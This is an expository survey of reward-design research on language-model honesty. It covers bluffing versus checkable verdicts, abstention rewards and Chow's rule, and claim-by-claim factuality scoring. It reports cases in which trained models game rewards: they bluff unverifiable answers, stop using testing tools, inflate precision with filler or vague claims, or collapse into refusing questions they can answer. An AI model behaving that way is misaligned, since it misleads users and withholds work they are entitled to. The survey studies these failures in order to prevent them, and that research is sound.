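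The extra pull fades during training. Once the model consistently calls correct programs correct, the groups for those programs contain only one verdict and no longer produce updates. W_o then approaches zero, κ shrinks with it, and the threshold returns to 1.

This theory is a first-order approximation, so it predicts the direction of one small step. It averages the effects that individual programs have on one another. Predicting where a run will end also requires knowing how p and κ change along the way.

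### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with pr/b above and below 1 in seven conditions. Four used a 3-billion-parameter model on Datalog problems with proofs two or three levels deep. In two of these, the model first had extra training with b = 0, which rewarded only valid certificates and raised p. Two other conditions used code models, and the last rewarded a model for either solving a grade-school math problem or admitting ignorance.

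They measured p before the main training. They counted a run as surviving if its final honesty was at least 60%, as collapsed if it was at most 20%, and as undecided in between. The table includes only ratios at which every run collapsed or every run survived. It gives the ones nearest the threshold, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Condition | p | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
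| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
| Datalog, two levels, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
| Datalog, three levels, extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

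No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. The evidence that the threshold is exactly 1 is weaker, because two of the brackets lie entirely below 1 and the code brackets would fit any value from 0.95 to 2. Most bracket endpoints are also based on only one run each. The ratio therefore looks more useful as a safety margin than as a precise prediction, at least for models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters trained for at most 200 steps.

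Comparing runs with the same r/b gives better evidence that p matters. On three-level Datalog with r/b = 1.39, the model's p was 0.66, so pr/b was 0.92, and none of three runs survived. After the extra training raised p to 0.77, pr/b was 1.07, and all three runs survived.

In the abstention condition, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so these rewards are equivalent to r = 1 + λ for a right answer, b = λ for "I don't know", and 0 for a wrong answer. The unchecked verdict here is "I don't know", and a collapsed model declines problems it could solve. The threshold is λ = p/(1 − p), which is about 2.34 for p = 0.701.

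At four times that penalty, both runs abstained on at least 99% of 500 test problems, including every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a quarter of it, they abstained on 1% and 3%. At 1.25 times the threshold (a ratio of 0.94), the model still answered 94% of problems and abstained mostly on hard ones. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, likewise found that a model can learn a useful policy when the reward for a safe fallback is lower than the model's success rate, but can collapse onto the fallback when the reward is higher.

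### A race between improving and giving up

Runs just below the threshold can recover because training can raise p. Each group with both verdicts favours the bluff, so attempts become rarer, but only valid certificates earn the checker's reward, so the remaining attempts become more reliable. Honesty recovers if p rises above b/r while attempts are still common, but if attempts die out first, GRPO has none left to reinforce. In the abstention run at 0.94, for example, answering became worthwhile once accuracy passed 75%, which the model reached within 40 steps.

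The arithmetic of one group could not show whether a model would get better at full attempts before it abandoned them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by replacing the checker with random rewards in a set of Datalog runs. An UNDERIVABLE verdict on an underivable problem received reward r with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not its certificate was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but writing better certificates did not increase it.

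Nine matched pairs of runs had a ratio below 1. With the checker, five runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. With random rewards, all nine collapsed. If the checker made no difference to survival, a result this lopsided would occur about 1.5% of the time. But eight of the nine pairs had ratios between 0.92 and 0.95, and in the one pair at 0.80 the run with the checker collapsed too. The results therefore don't show that a checker prevents collapse in most runs with ratios below 1.

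The four checked runs at a reward of 0.95 came close to failing. Their honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. At that reward, attempts needed to succeed about 81% of the time to match a bluff, and their success rate, p, rose from 77% to 86–87%. To check whether the model had raised p just by attempting easier problems, Bottman and Oblomkov compared its later attempts with the original model's attempts at the same problems. By the end of training, attempts succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than the original model's had overall. About 11 of those points came from better certificates and 1 from the choice of problems.

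They also built a simulation of the race and recorded its forecast for three-level Datalog at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none of the three survived. This is a modest success, since simply comparing the ratio with 1 also predicts failure. A more distinctive forecast was that the checked runs would stay more honest than those with random rewards. The checked runs ended 20–47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the runs with random rewards.

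### The early dip

Above the threshold, honesty can fall sharply before it rises. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 26% after 10 steps and none after 30, but the rate was back to 39% by step 100. Phi-3.5-mini's rate fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% by step 200. Either run would probably have looked like a collapse if it had been stopped at step 40. A ratio above 1 prevented a permanent collapse, but both models still found fewer bugs at the end of these runs than before training.

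The dip was milder on two-level Datalog. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty under the checker fell from 99% to 84–94% and then returned to 94–98%. In the theory, κ causes the dip because it is large until the model's verdicts on the other kind of problem have settled. The predicted turning points were 4 to 8 steps too early, even after allowing for the optimiser's momentum, which carries the effect of earlier updates forward.

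A more direct test is to remove the correct programs from the training set, which makes κ zero. Bottman and Oblomkov did this once, with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 1.25. The dip disappeared, and after 10 steps the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy. But the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% before training to 0% after 30 steps. The correct programs had caused the dip, but they had also kept the model from calling everything buggy.

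### Paying too much for bugs

A high enough r has a similar effect even when the training set includes correct programs. The table gives each code model's results at the end of training on 337 buggy and 337 correct test programs. "All" is the average of the two percentages, which is the share of all 674 programs that the model judged correctly.

| pr/b | Qwen: buggy called buggy | Qwen: correct called correct | Qwen: all | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct | Phi: all |
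|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73.0% | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68.0% | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% | 66% | 78% | 72.0% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69.0% | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. These runs are still among the best by the definition of honesty, because the models called 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy. That definition counts only buggy programs, so a model that called every program buggy would score 100%.

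The right-hand column for each model is nearly flat apart from the collapse at 0.95. Even at a ratio of 2, the gains over the starting models are only 3.5 and 2.5 points, small enough to be noise. The rewards mostly changed which verdict the models favored and did little to help them tell buggy programs from correct ones. The models did get better at writing counterexamples, which were valid 80% and 77% of the time at a ratio of 2, up from 73% and 71%.

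The average rewards explain the lean toward BUGGY. If a model thinks a program has a bug with probability q, answering BUGGY earns about q × pr on average and answering CORRECT earns b. BUGGY therefore has the higher average reward whenever q is greater than b/(pr). The model needs to be more than 80% sure that there is a bug at a ratio of 1.25, more than 50% sure at 2, and more than 33% sure at 3. A model that could always recognise a bug would judge every program correctly at any of these ratios, so the harm from setting the reward for BUGGY too high depends on how unsure the model is.

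Bottman and Oblomkov reach a similar limit from the gradients. Updates from buggy programs begin to outweigh those from correct ones, even on the correct programs, when p̃r/b passes

1 + (W_o c)/(s′ W_t b)

where s′ measures how strongly updates from buggy programs affect the verdict on correct ones. For both code models this gives a ceiling of about 2.15 to 2.2 for pr/b. The results at 2 and 3 fit that prediction, but a single run per model at each ratio cannot locate the ceiling any more closely. The damage at 3 was also worse earlier on, when the two models called as few as 13% and 30% of correct programs correct, so longer training might have repaired more of it.

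Too small a reward for certificates thus favours the verdict that can't be checked, while too large a reward favours the one that can, even on programs with no valid certificate. For the two code models, the range that avoids both failures was very narrow. Honesty should rise from the first step only above a ratio of about 2.1, and results on correct programs should start to worsen at about 2.2.

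Datalog allows a higher ratio because a derivable goal has its own certificate, which earns a reward of 1. The predicted ceiling for the two-level model is about 4, and even at the highest ratio, 3, the model recognised 98% of derivable goals. A designer who can check both verdicts can also avoid the problem by giving no reward for an unsupported verdict. The preliminary Datalog training did this, and honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%.

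The run without correct programs has a parallel in models that repair code. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on buggy programs alone, with a reward for passing unit tests. They then asked the models to debug 1,512 programs that had no bugs. After training, the share of programs left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 36.6% to 30.7% for the 9-billion model and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the 27-billion model. Because these are the same models before and after training, the change is good evidence that the training encouraged needless edits. However, the share of programs that failed their tests after debugging also fell, slightly for the 4-billion-parameter model and by more for the other two.

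Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for fixing the bug while changing few unnecessary lines. This better measure of the repair discouraged the models from inventing bugs, even though they still trained only on buggy programs. They now left 46–52% of bug-free programs unchanged and fixed real bugs about as well as under the unit-test reward.

### Generous pay, then a cut

Since p rises and κ falls during training, a model might later withstand a low r that would have made it collapse at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose a "generous, then cut" schedule. Training starts with a high r and a working checker. The designer lowers r once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the new value.

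They tried this on two-level Datalog by training for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cutting r. The new ratio would have been 0.95 with the original p, but p had risen to 0.866, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps, whereas it had dipped deeply in all the models trained with the lower r from the start.

The difference was larger on three-level Datalog, where the generous phase was the extra training with b = 0. At the same reduced reward, three runs that began with this phase stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78–82%, while three runs without it fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. All three successful runs continued from the same model trained in the generous phase, which also had 200 more training steps in total. The comparison therefore shows that the whole schedule worked, but not how much of the benefit came from the order of the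 reward levels.

When the generous phase on two-level Datalog used random rewards, p stayed at 0.76 and honesty fell to 29% after the cut, but it recovered to 83% once the checker was in use. The generous phase thus seems to help partly by improving the certificates and partly by keeping attempts common. The recovery also suggests that the ratio may not need to exceed 1 before the cut.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on Datalog, but it would be most useful on code. Generous rewards made models reject correct programs on code, so there is a good reason to cut them there. On Datalog, a designer could keep the generous rewards because they did little harm to the other verdict.

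### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that labels every goal derivable may have lost the ability to recognise underivable ones or may only have stopped reporting them. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's internal activations. They fitted it to the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model.

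The probe scored the derivable problem higher than the underivable one in 92–99% of pairs. The collapsed models therefore still represented the difference, although their answers almost never reflected it.

The probe's scores for underivable problems had risen, however, so with its original cutoff it classed 55–98% of them as derivable, in agreement with the models' false verdicts. The gap between its scores for derivable and underivable problems remained. New probes fitted to the collapsed models classified at least 97.5% of problems correctly, which confirms that the models still encoded whether a problem was derivable.

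A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes an answer. But the result suggests that these models lost the habit of reporting the truth more than the ability to recognise it. A better reward alone might not restore the habit once the models no longer attempt truthful reports.

### A larger judge that stopped testing

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related shortcut in a 35-billion-parameter model. The model judged whether a program correctly solved a competitive-programming problem, and it could write and run tests first. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded it only for the right verdict. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so it could earn most of the reward by rejecting everything.

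The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's average use of its testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. The easy answer here was the equivalent of BUGGY, the verdict that evidence can support, because the reward did not require that evidence.

Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward for rejecting a program depend on a counterexample. Out of a possible 1, the model received 0.05 for the correct verdict alone, another 0.75 for a valid input that broke the program, and the remaining 0.2 for smaller steps. It also received 1 for correctly accepting a program. Unlike Bottman and Oblomkov, they checked acceptances against the official tests during training, so the model was rewarded for accepting a faulty program only if those tests missed the fault.

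With this reward, the model's accuracy on programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Across these programs and another collection, the share of faulty programs for which it found a valid counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. The judge is roughly ten times the size of Bottman and Oblomkov's models, so rewarding evidence can work with larger models, at least when tests also check the verdict that a program is correct.

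Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5 whenever the model accepted a faulty program. This favors rejection, much as raising r does. On the harder contest problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final system, where a false rejection could discard the only working solution among several candidates.

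## Models that may answer "I don't know"

A model has an incentive to guess if the reward for "I don't know" is too low. If the reward is too high, the model may decline questions it could have answered, as happened in the grade-school abstention runs that heavily penalized mistakes.

Selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, measures a system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower risk, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage.

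### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 4, the threshold rises to 80%.

Some training systems instead fix the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and vary the reward a for abstaining. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it earns more than abstaining when p is above (1 + a)/2. This threshold is 50% when a is 0 and 5% when a is −0.9.

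### Why reward an admission of ignorance

Plain accuracy scoring sets λ to zero, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most. A developer who optimises a model for these benchmarks rewards it for guessing.

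Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is Chow's rule solved for λ. This formula gives a penalty of 9 for a threshold of 90% and 3 for a threshold of 75%, though they list the second as 2. A single model could then follow a different threshold on each question.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, put a fixed version of this idea into training. They used GRPO on factual questions, with two different rewards. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a benchmark called CRAG, where the model could consult retrieved documents:

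| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-level reward penalised "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, and the model almost stopped saying it. Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level one reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by about 20 points.

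### A small change in the reward

If training followed Chow's rule, a designer could control how cautious a model is by adjusting the abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with abstention rewards from −1 to 0. The models answered from memory the factual questions in Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

When the reward for abstaining was −1, abstaining was no better than being wrong, and the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage fell sharply on all three collections, although an ideal answerer would have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Raising the reward further made little difference. The table shows coverage, followed by the accuracy of the answers given, for three of the study's rewards.

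| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7%, 59.7% | 19.5%, 72.9% | 73.9%, 83.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6%, 59.5% | 19.7%, 70.9% | 72.7%, 83.8% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0%, 62.3% | 23.2%, 70.7% | 72.7%, 84.8% |

Coverage can stay stable even when a model follows the rule, because few questions fall between the thresholds if the model either knows an answer well or not at all. But a model that answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right would get at least 75% of its answers right, and the models trained at +0.5 fell short of that on two of the collections. On PopQA, coverage also rose slightly when the reward for abstaining increased.

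GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain both the sudden drop and the narrow range. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question. Suppose one abstains, four are wrong, and the abstention reward is −0.9. The abstention's reward is only 0.1 higher than a wrong answer's, but the division gives it an advantage of +2, the same as if abstaining had earned 0. If one of the other four answers is right instead, the abstention's advantage is only about −0.4.

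Averaged over all possible outcomes of the four attempts, training favours abstaining when the chance of being right is below about 30%, instead of the intended 5%. By the same calculation, the threshold rises from 25% to about 38% when the abstention reward is −0.5, and falls from 75% to about 62% when it is +0.5. When four of the five answers are abstentions, the threshold is 50% for any abstention reward between −1 and +1. Repeating the sweep without the division would test this explanation.

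Zhang and colleagues checked how the starting model had done on the questions that the model trained at 0 declined. It had answered 12.6% of them correctly on Natural Questions, 8.3% on PopQA and 13.8% on TriviaQA. Declining such questions is mostly sensible for the model trained at 0, which should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The model trained at −0.9 had similar coverage, which suggests that it declined similar questions. If so, it was too cautious, because its threshold was only 5%.

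The reward had a larger effect when Wei and colleagues varied it on CRAG. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions at a reward of −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. They used a different model and gave it retrieved documents, and either difference could explain the larger effect.

### How a model can come to refuse everything

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how training can make a model refuse to answer even questions it knows the answers to. What they call a collapse law applies when always answering would lose points on average and the model's decisions to answer different questions are closely linked.

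Suppose λ is 4, and the model would get half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.75 on an easy question and −3 on a hard one, so an ideal model would answer only the easy half. But if one shared tendency largely governs whether the model answers, the hard questions lower that tendency four times as strongly as the easy ones raise it, and the model starts to refuse both kinds.

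As a model answers less often, the reward becomes less able to correct its abstention. The reward's effect on the tendency to answer is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers, so the effect is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. With groups of eight responses and an answer rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain only abstentions and produce no update, even on questions the model could have answered.

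Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it pulls the model back only weakly once the model rarely answers. This pull is also proportional to h(1 − h), multiplied by how far the model has moved in log-odds. If the starting model answered 90% of the time, the pull is about 480 times weaker at an answer rate of 0.01% than at 50%, even though the model has moved much further.

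The penalty averages over what the model currently writes, so answers it no longer gives hardly count. A model that starts out answering 90% of the time and ends up never answering incurs a penalty of only ln 10, or about 2.3, before multiplication by a small coefficient such as 0.001. The reverse form of the penalty averages over what the starting model would write. It grows without limit as answers disappear, so the model would keep giving some of them.

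Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.125 toward 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. Discarding unanimous groups and sampling new ones doesn't help either, because Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected push per generated answer unchanged.

The researchers tested the mechanism by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions where always answering lost points overall. The model's first token had to be either a marker for answering or a refusal. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

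In a control, the researchers removed only the reward's effect on the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the penalty on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000. The researchers did not test refusals that the model phrased in its own words.

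The collapse law does not explain the drop that Zhang and colleagues saw when abstaining scored −0.9. Their figures imply that the starting model got about 33% of Natural Questions, 20% of PopQA and 60% of TriviaQA right, so always answering would have scored far higher than always abstaining. Even when abstaining scored 0, and always answering would have lost points on Natural Questions and PopQA, the models did not stop answering altogether. They could evidently treat questions whose answers they knew differently from those whose answers they didn't.

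### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to have the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The decision to withhold an answer comes later, when a separate rule compares c with Chow's threshold. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes the expected reward highest when the reported confidence c equals q, the probability that the answer is right. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), which pushes c toward q from either side. This push does not disappear the way the push toward answering does, because the model always reports a number.

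The weight α must be greater than 1 to keep the model from choosing answers that are easy to predict will be wrong. Without the αY term, a model that gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.79, but it gets 1 if it gives a certainly wrong answer and reports zero confidence. With α = 2, the average reward for the first answer rises to 1.39, while the reward for the certainly wrong answer stays at 1.

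In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward raised coverage from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A small classifier read confidence from the model's internal activations, so the results do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Caution or avoidance

Declining hard questions is useful caution if the model would probably have got them wrong. To find out, an evaluator can make the model answer the questions it declined and compare its success rate with Chow's threshold. Groups of similar questions should be checked separately, because the overall success rate can be low even if the model would usually answer a few of the questions correctly. The collapsed model's 94–97% is a clear case of avoidance.

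An and Xu (2025) use a similar comparison in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They sort questions by whether the model answered them correctly before training, then count how many of each kind it answers or declines afterwards. This distinguishes declining questions the model could previously answer from declining those it couldn't, although a lucky guess before training can cause a question to be counted as known.

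They applied it to R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to mark its own likely mistakes as "unsure". After training Llama3-8B-Instruct on one kind of question, they tested it on science exam questions, where its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 14.6%. Their scores imply that the model declined to answer about 81% of the questions it had got wrong before the training, but also about 71% of those it had got right. Supervised training, like reinforcement learning, can therefore produce avoidance.

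An and Xu instead sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and rewarded the model for marking an answer "sure" only if at least five agreed. A separate reward for correctness discouraged the model from consistently giving the same wrong answer. On the same science questions, the resulting model declined to answer about 46% of those it had previously got wrong and 14% of those it had got right. It missed more of its own errors but was much better at distinguishing the questions it had got wrong from those it had got right.

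### Adjusting the reward for each question

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model abstain during training but adjust the advantage of each abstention using the other answers in the group. If a share s of the attempted answers is right, they add 1 − 2s to that advantage. The adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt is wrong to −1 when every attempt is right. They make it after GRPO's normalisation because changing the reward itself also weakened the signal for right answers on hard questions.

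This strengthens the push on both sides of the 50% threshold without moving the threshold. It has no effect on a group made up entirely of abstentions, which contains no attempts to learn from, so it cannot undo a full collapse into abstention.

The measured benefit is small. In a single training run, Pan and colleagues' method had better abstention scores than the three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to chance, and its average accuracy was almost the same. Scaling the adjustment by 0.3 made both measures much worse, while scaling it by 0.5 or 1 worked well. This uneven pattern suggests that the results may depend heavily on the particular run.

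### Stopping partway through a solution

A model's chance of solving a problem may not be clear from the problem's wording, but it can become clearer as the model works. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the final answer will be right. Generation stops if the estimate falls below a threshold. The language model does not change, so this method cannot make it drift.

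Phi-3 normally solved 16% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the system declined 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to decline before the solution began or at a fixed point in it. A stronger Qwen model normally solved 43%, and the same comparison gave 91% for the system and 75% for the best other method.

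A system that answers so few problems can be highly accurate and still avoid many it could have solved. Out of 100 problems, the Qwen system would answer about nine correctly and one incorrectly, and would abandon about 34 that the model would have solved. Abandoning them could make sense if mistakes are very harmful or if a stronger model takes over those problems. A user who wants more answers can lower the threshold. On new problems, the share of problems abandoned was within about 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

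Stopping early also saves computation, though less than declining at the outset. But it can cut off a solution that looks hopeless halfway through and might have recovered. The researchers' proof that their rule beats waiting until a fixed point assumes that such recoveries don't happen and that the estimates are perfect.

### Setting coverage after training

Zhang and colleagues also separate answering from abstaining, but they decide whether to withhold an answer only after the model has finished it. They train the model for accuracy alone, then fit a classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether each answer is right. Users can choose what share of questions get answered by changing the threshold for that estimate. The reward encourages guessing, but the guesses still have to pass the classifier. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement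 Learning* offers similar control by training the model to output its probability of being right and to abstain when that probability is below a level the user sets.

At the same coverage, the accuracy-trained models had an average risk about 1.5 percentage points lower than models trained with the three-level reward, and they did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. For the other two models, average risk was 0.3 points higher with accuracy training than with the three-level reward.

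The same study suggests that the three-level reward taught the models little about when to abstain. Models trained with an abstention reward of 0 declined some questions, and the starting models had got 84.3% of those wrong. Zhang and colleagues then withheld the same number of the starting models' answers, choosing the questions on which ten sampled answers disagreed most, and 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. When the trained and starting models answered the same share of questions, the trained models had a lower error rate mainly because they had become better at answering, rather than at choosing which questions to decline.

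## Long answers graded claim by claim

A model that writes a long answer can leave out individual claims without refusing the whole question. Several training methods now set the reward by counting claims. A language model splits the answer into short factual statements, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The usual score is precision, the share of claims that are supported.

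Suppose someone asks for a biography of a little-known chemist. Here are five possible answers:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Supported claims about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 20 | 14 | 70% | 14 |
| Only the safest facts | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Full answer with four wrong details made vaguer | 20 | 18 | 90% | 18 |
| Full answer plus 20 facts about chemistry | 40 | 34 | 85% | 14 |
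| One fact about her and 29 about chemistry | 30 | 30 | 100% | 1 |

Every change to the full answer raises precision, but only the vaguer version gives the reader more true information about the chemist. The last answer has perfect precision but is almost useless. "Filler" means claims that are true but don't address the question.

### Saying less

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B with a factual reward that averaged a truthfulness score over all the claims in an answer. Precision on biographies rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, recall (the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32, capped at 1) fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other collections, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time, respectively.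 Brevity can't fully explain these low rates, because recall rose slightly on the first of the two collections.

To fix this, the researchers also rewarded coverage. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important supported ones. When the factual reward was split equally between truthfulness and the checklist, biography precision reached 61.2%, LongWiki recall was 0.681, and the two win rates were 94.6% and 65.5%. With the checklist alone, the win rates were 95.0% and 81.5% even though precision on LongWiki fell slightly, so a judge's preference is a poor measure of truth.

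Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a more extreme case when they trained one model with five published methods. The version trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. The cause was supervised training on short answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began. The average was still 3 words after reinforcement learning.

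### True but beside the point

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested rewards for precision, detail and relevance on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If an answer makes T claims and F of them have support, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

where w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Adding 1 to T makes very short answers less attractive, since a single supported claim earns 0.5 and fifty earn 0.98.

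The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
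| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best precision and the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both factual scores. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

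Rewarding relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision 23.1 points above the original model's and 23% more supported claims. The claim counts are almost the same as for the model trained on precision alone, so it would be hard to tell from them which model gave more relevant answers. Putting more weight on detail raised the number of supported claims to 88% above the original model's, but the win rate fell back to 45.7%, even though the reward still included relevance.

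The model's win rate was 51.0% after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 43.5% after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that rewarding precision alone made the answers less useful. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to prefer the more precise of two answers of similar length. Its win rate was only 37.8%, so limiting differences in length is not enough to prevent the problem.

The evidence that the relevance term fixed the problem is less independent, because the term rewards answers that a judge model rates above the original model's, and the win rate measures the same thing with a different judge model. No people checked the answers.

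### A failed reproduction

Amatya and colleagues got much weaker results with the same method. On biographies, Chen and colleagues reported that precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. Amatya and colleagues measured a rise from 35.8% to 36.9%, with fewer supported claims than before. They also trained a version without the relevance term and found that including the term had no measurable benefit.

Their run is weak evidence against the full method, as they acknowledge. It used 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward barely rose, so the model had learned little from the reward as a whole and was unlikely to show any benefit from the relevance term.

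Their more useful contribution was to count filler, which Chen and colleagues had not done. Among the methods that produced long answers, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained at least one filler claim. Filler made up a much smaller share of the claims themselves, and the untrained model wrote it too:

| Questions | Model | Supported claims | Supported and relevant | Filler share of supported claims |
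|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Untrained | 12.0 | 10.6 | 12% |
| Biographies | Trained with Chen and colleagues' reward | 10.1 | 9.0 | 11% |
| General factual requests | Untrained | 19.9 | 15.9 | 20% |
| General factual requests | Trained with Chen and colleagues' reward | 17.6 | 13.2 | 25% |

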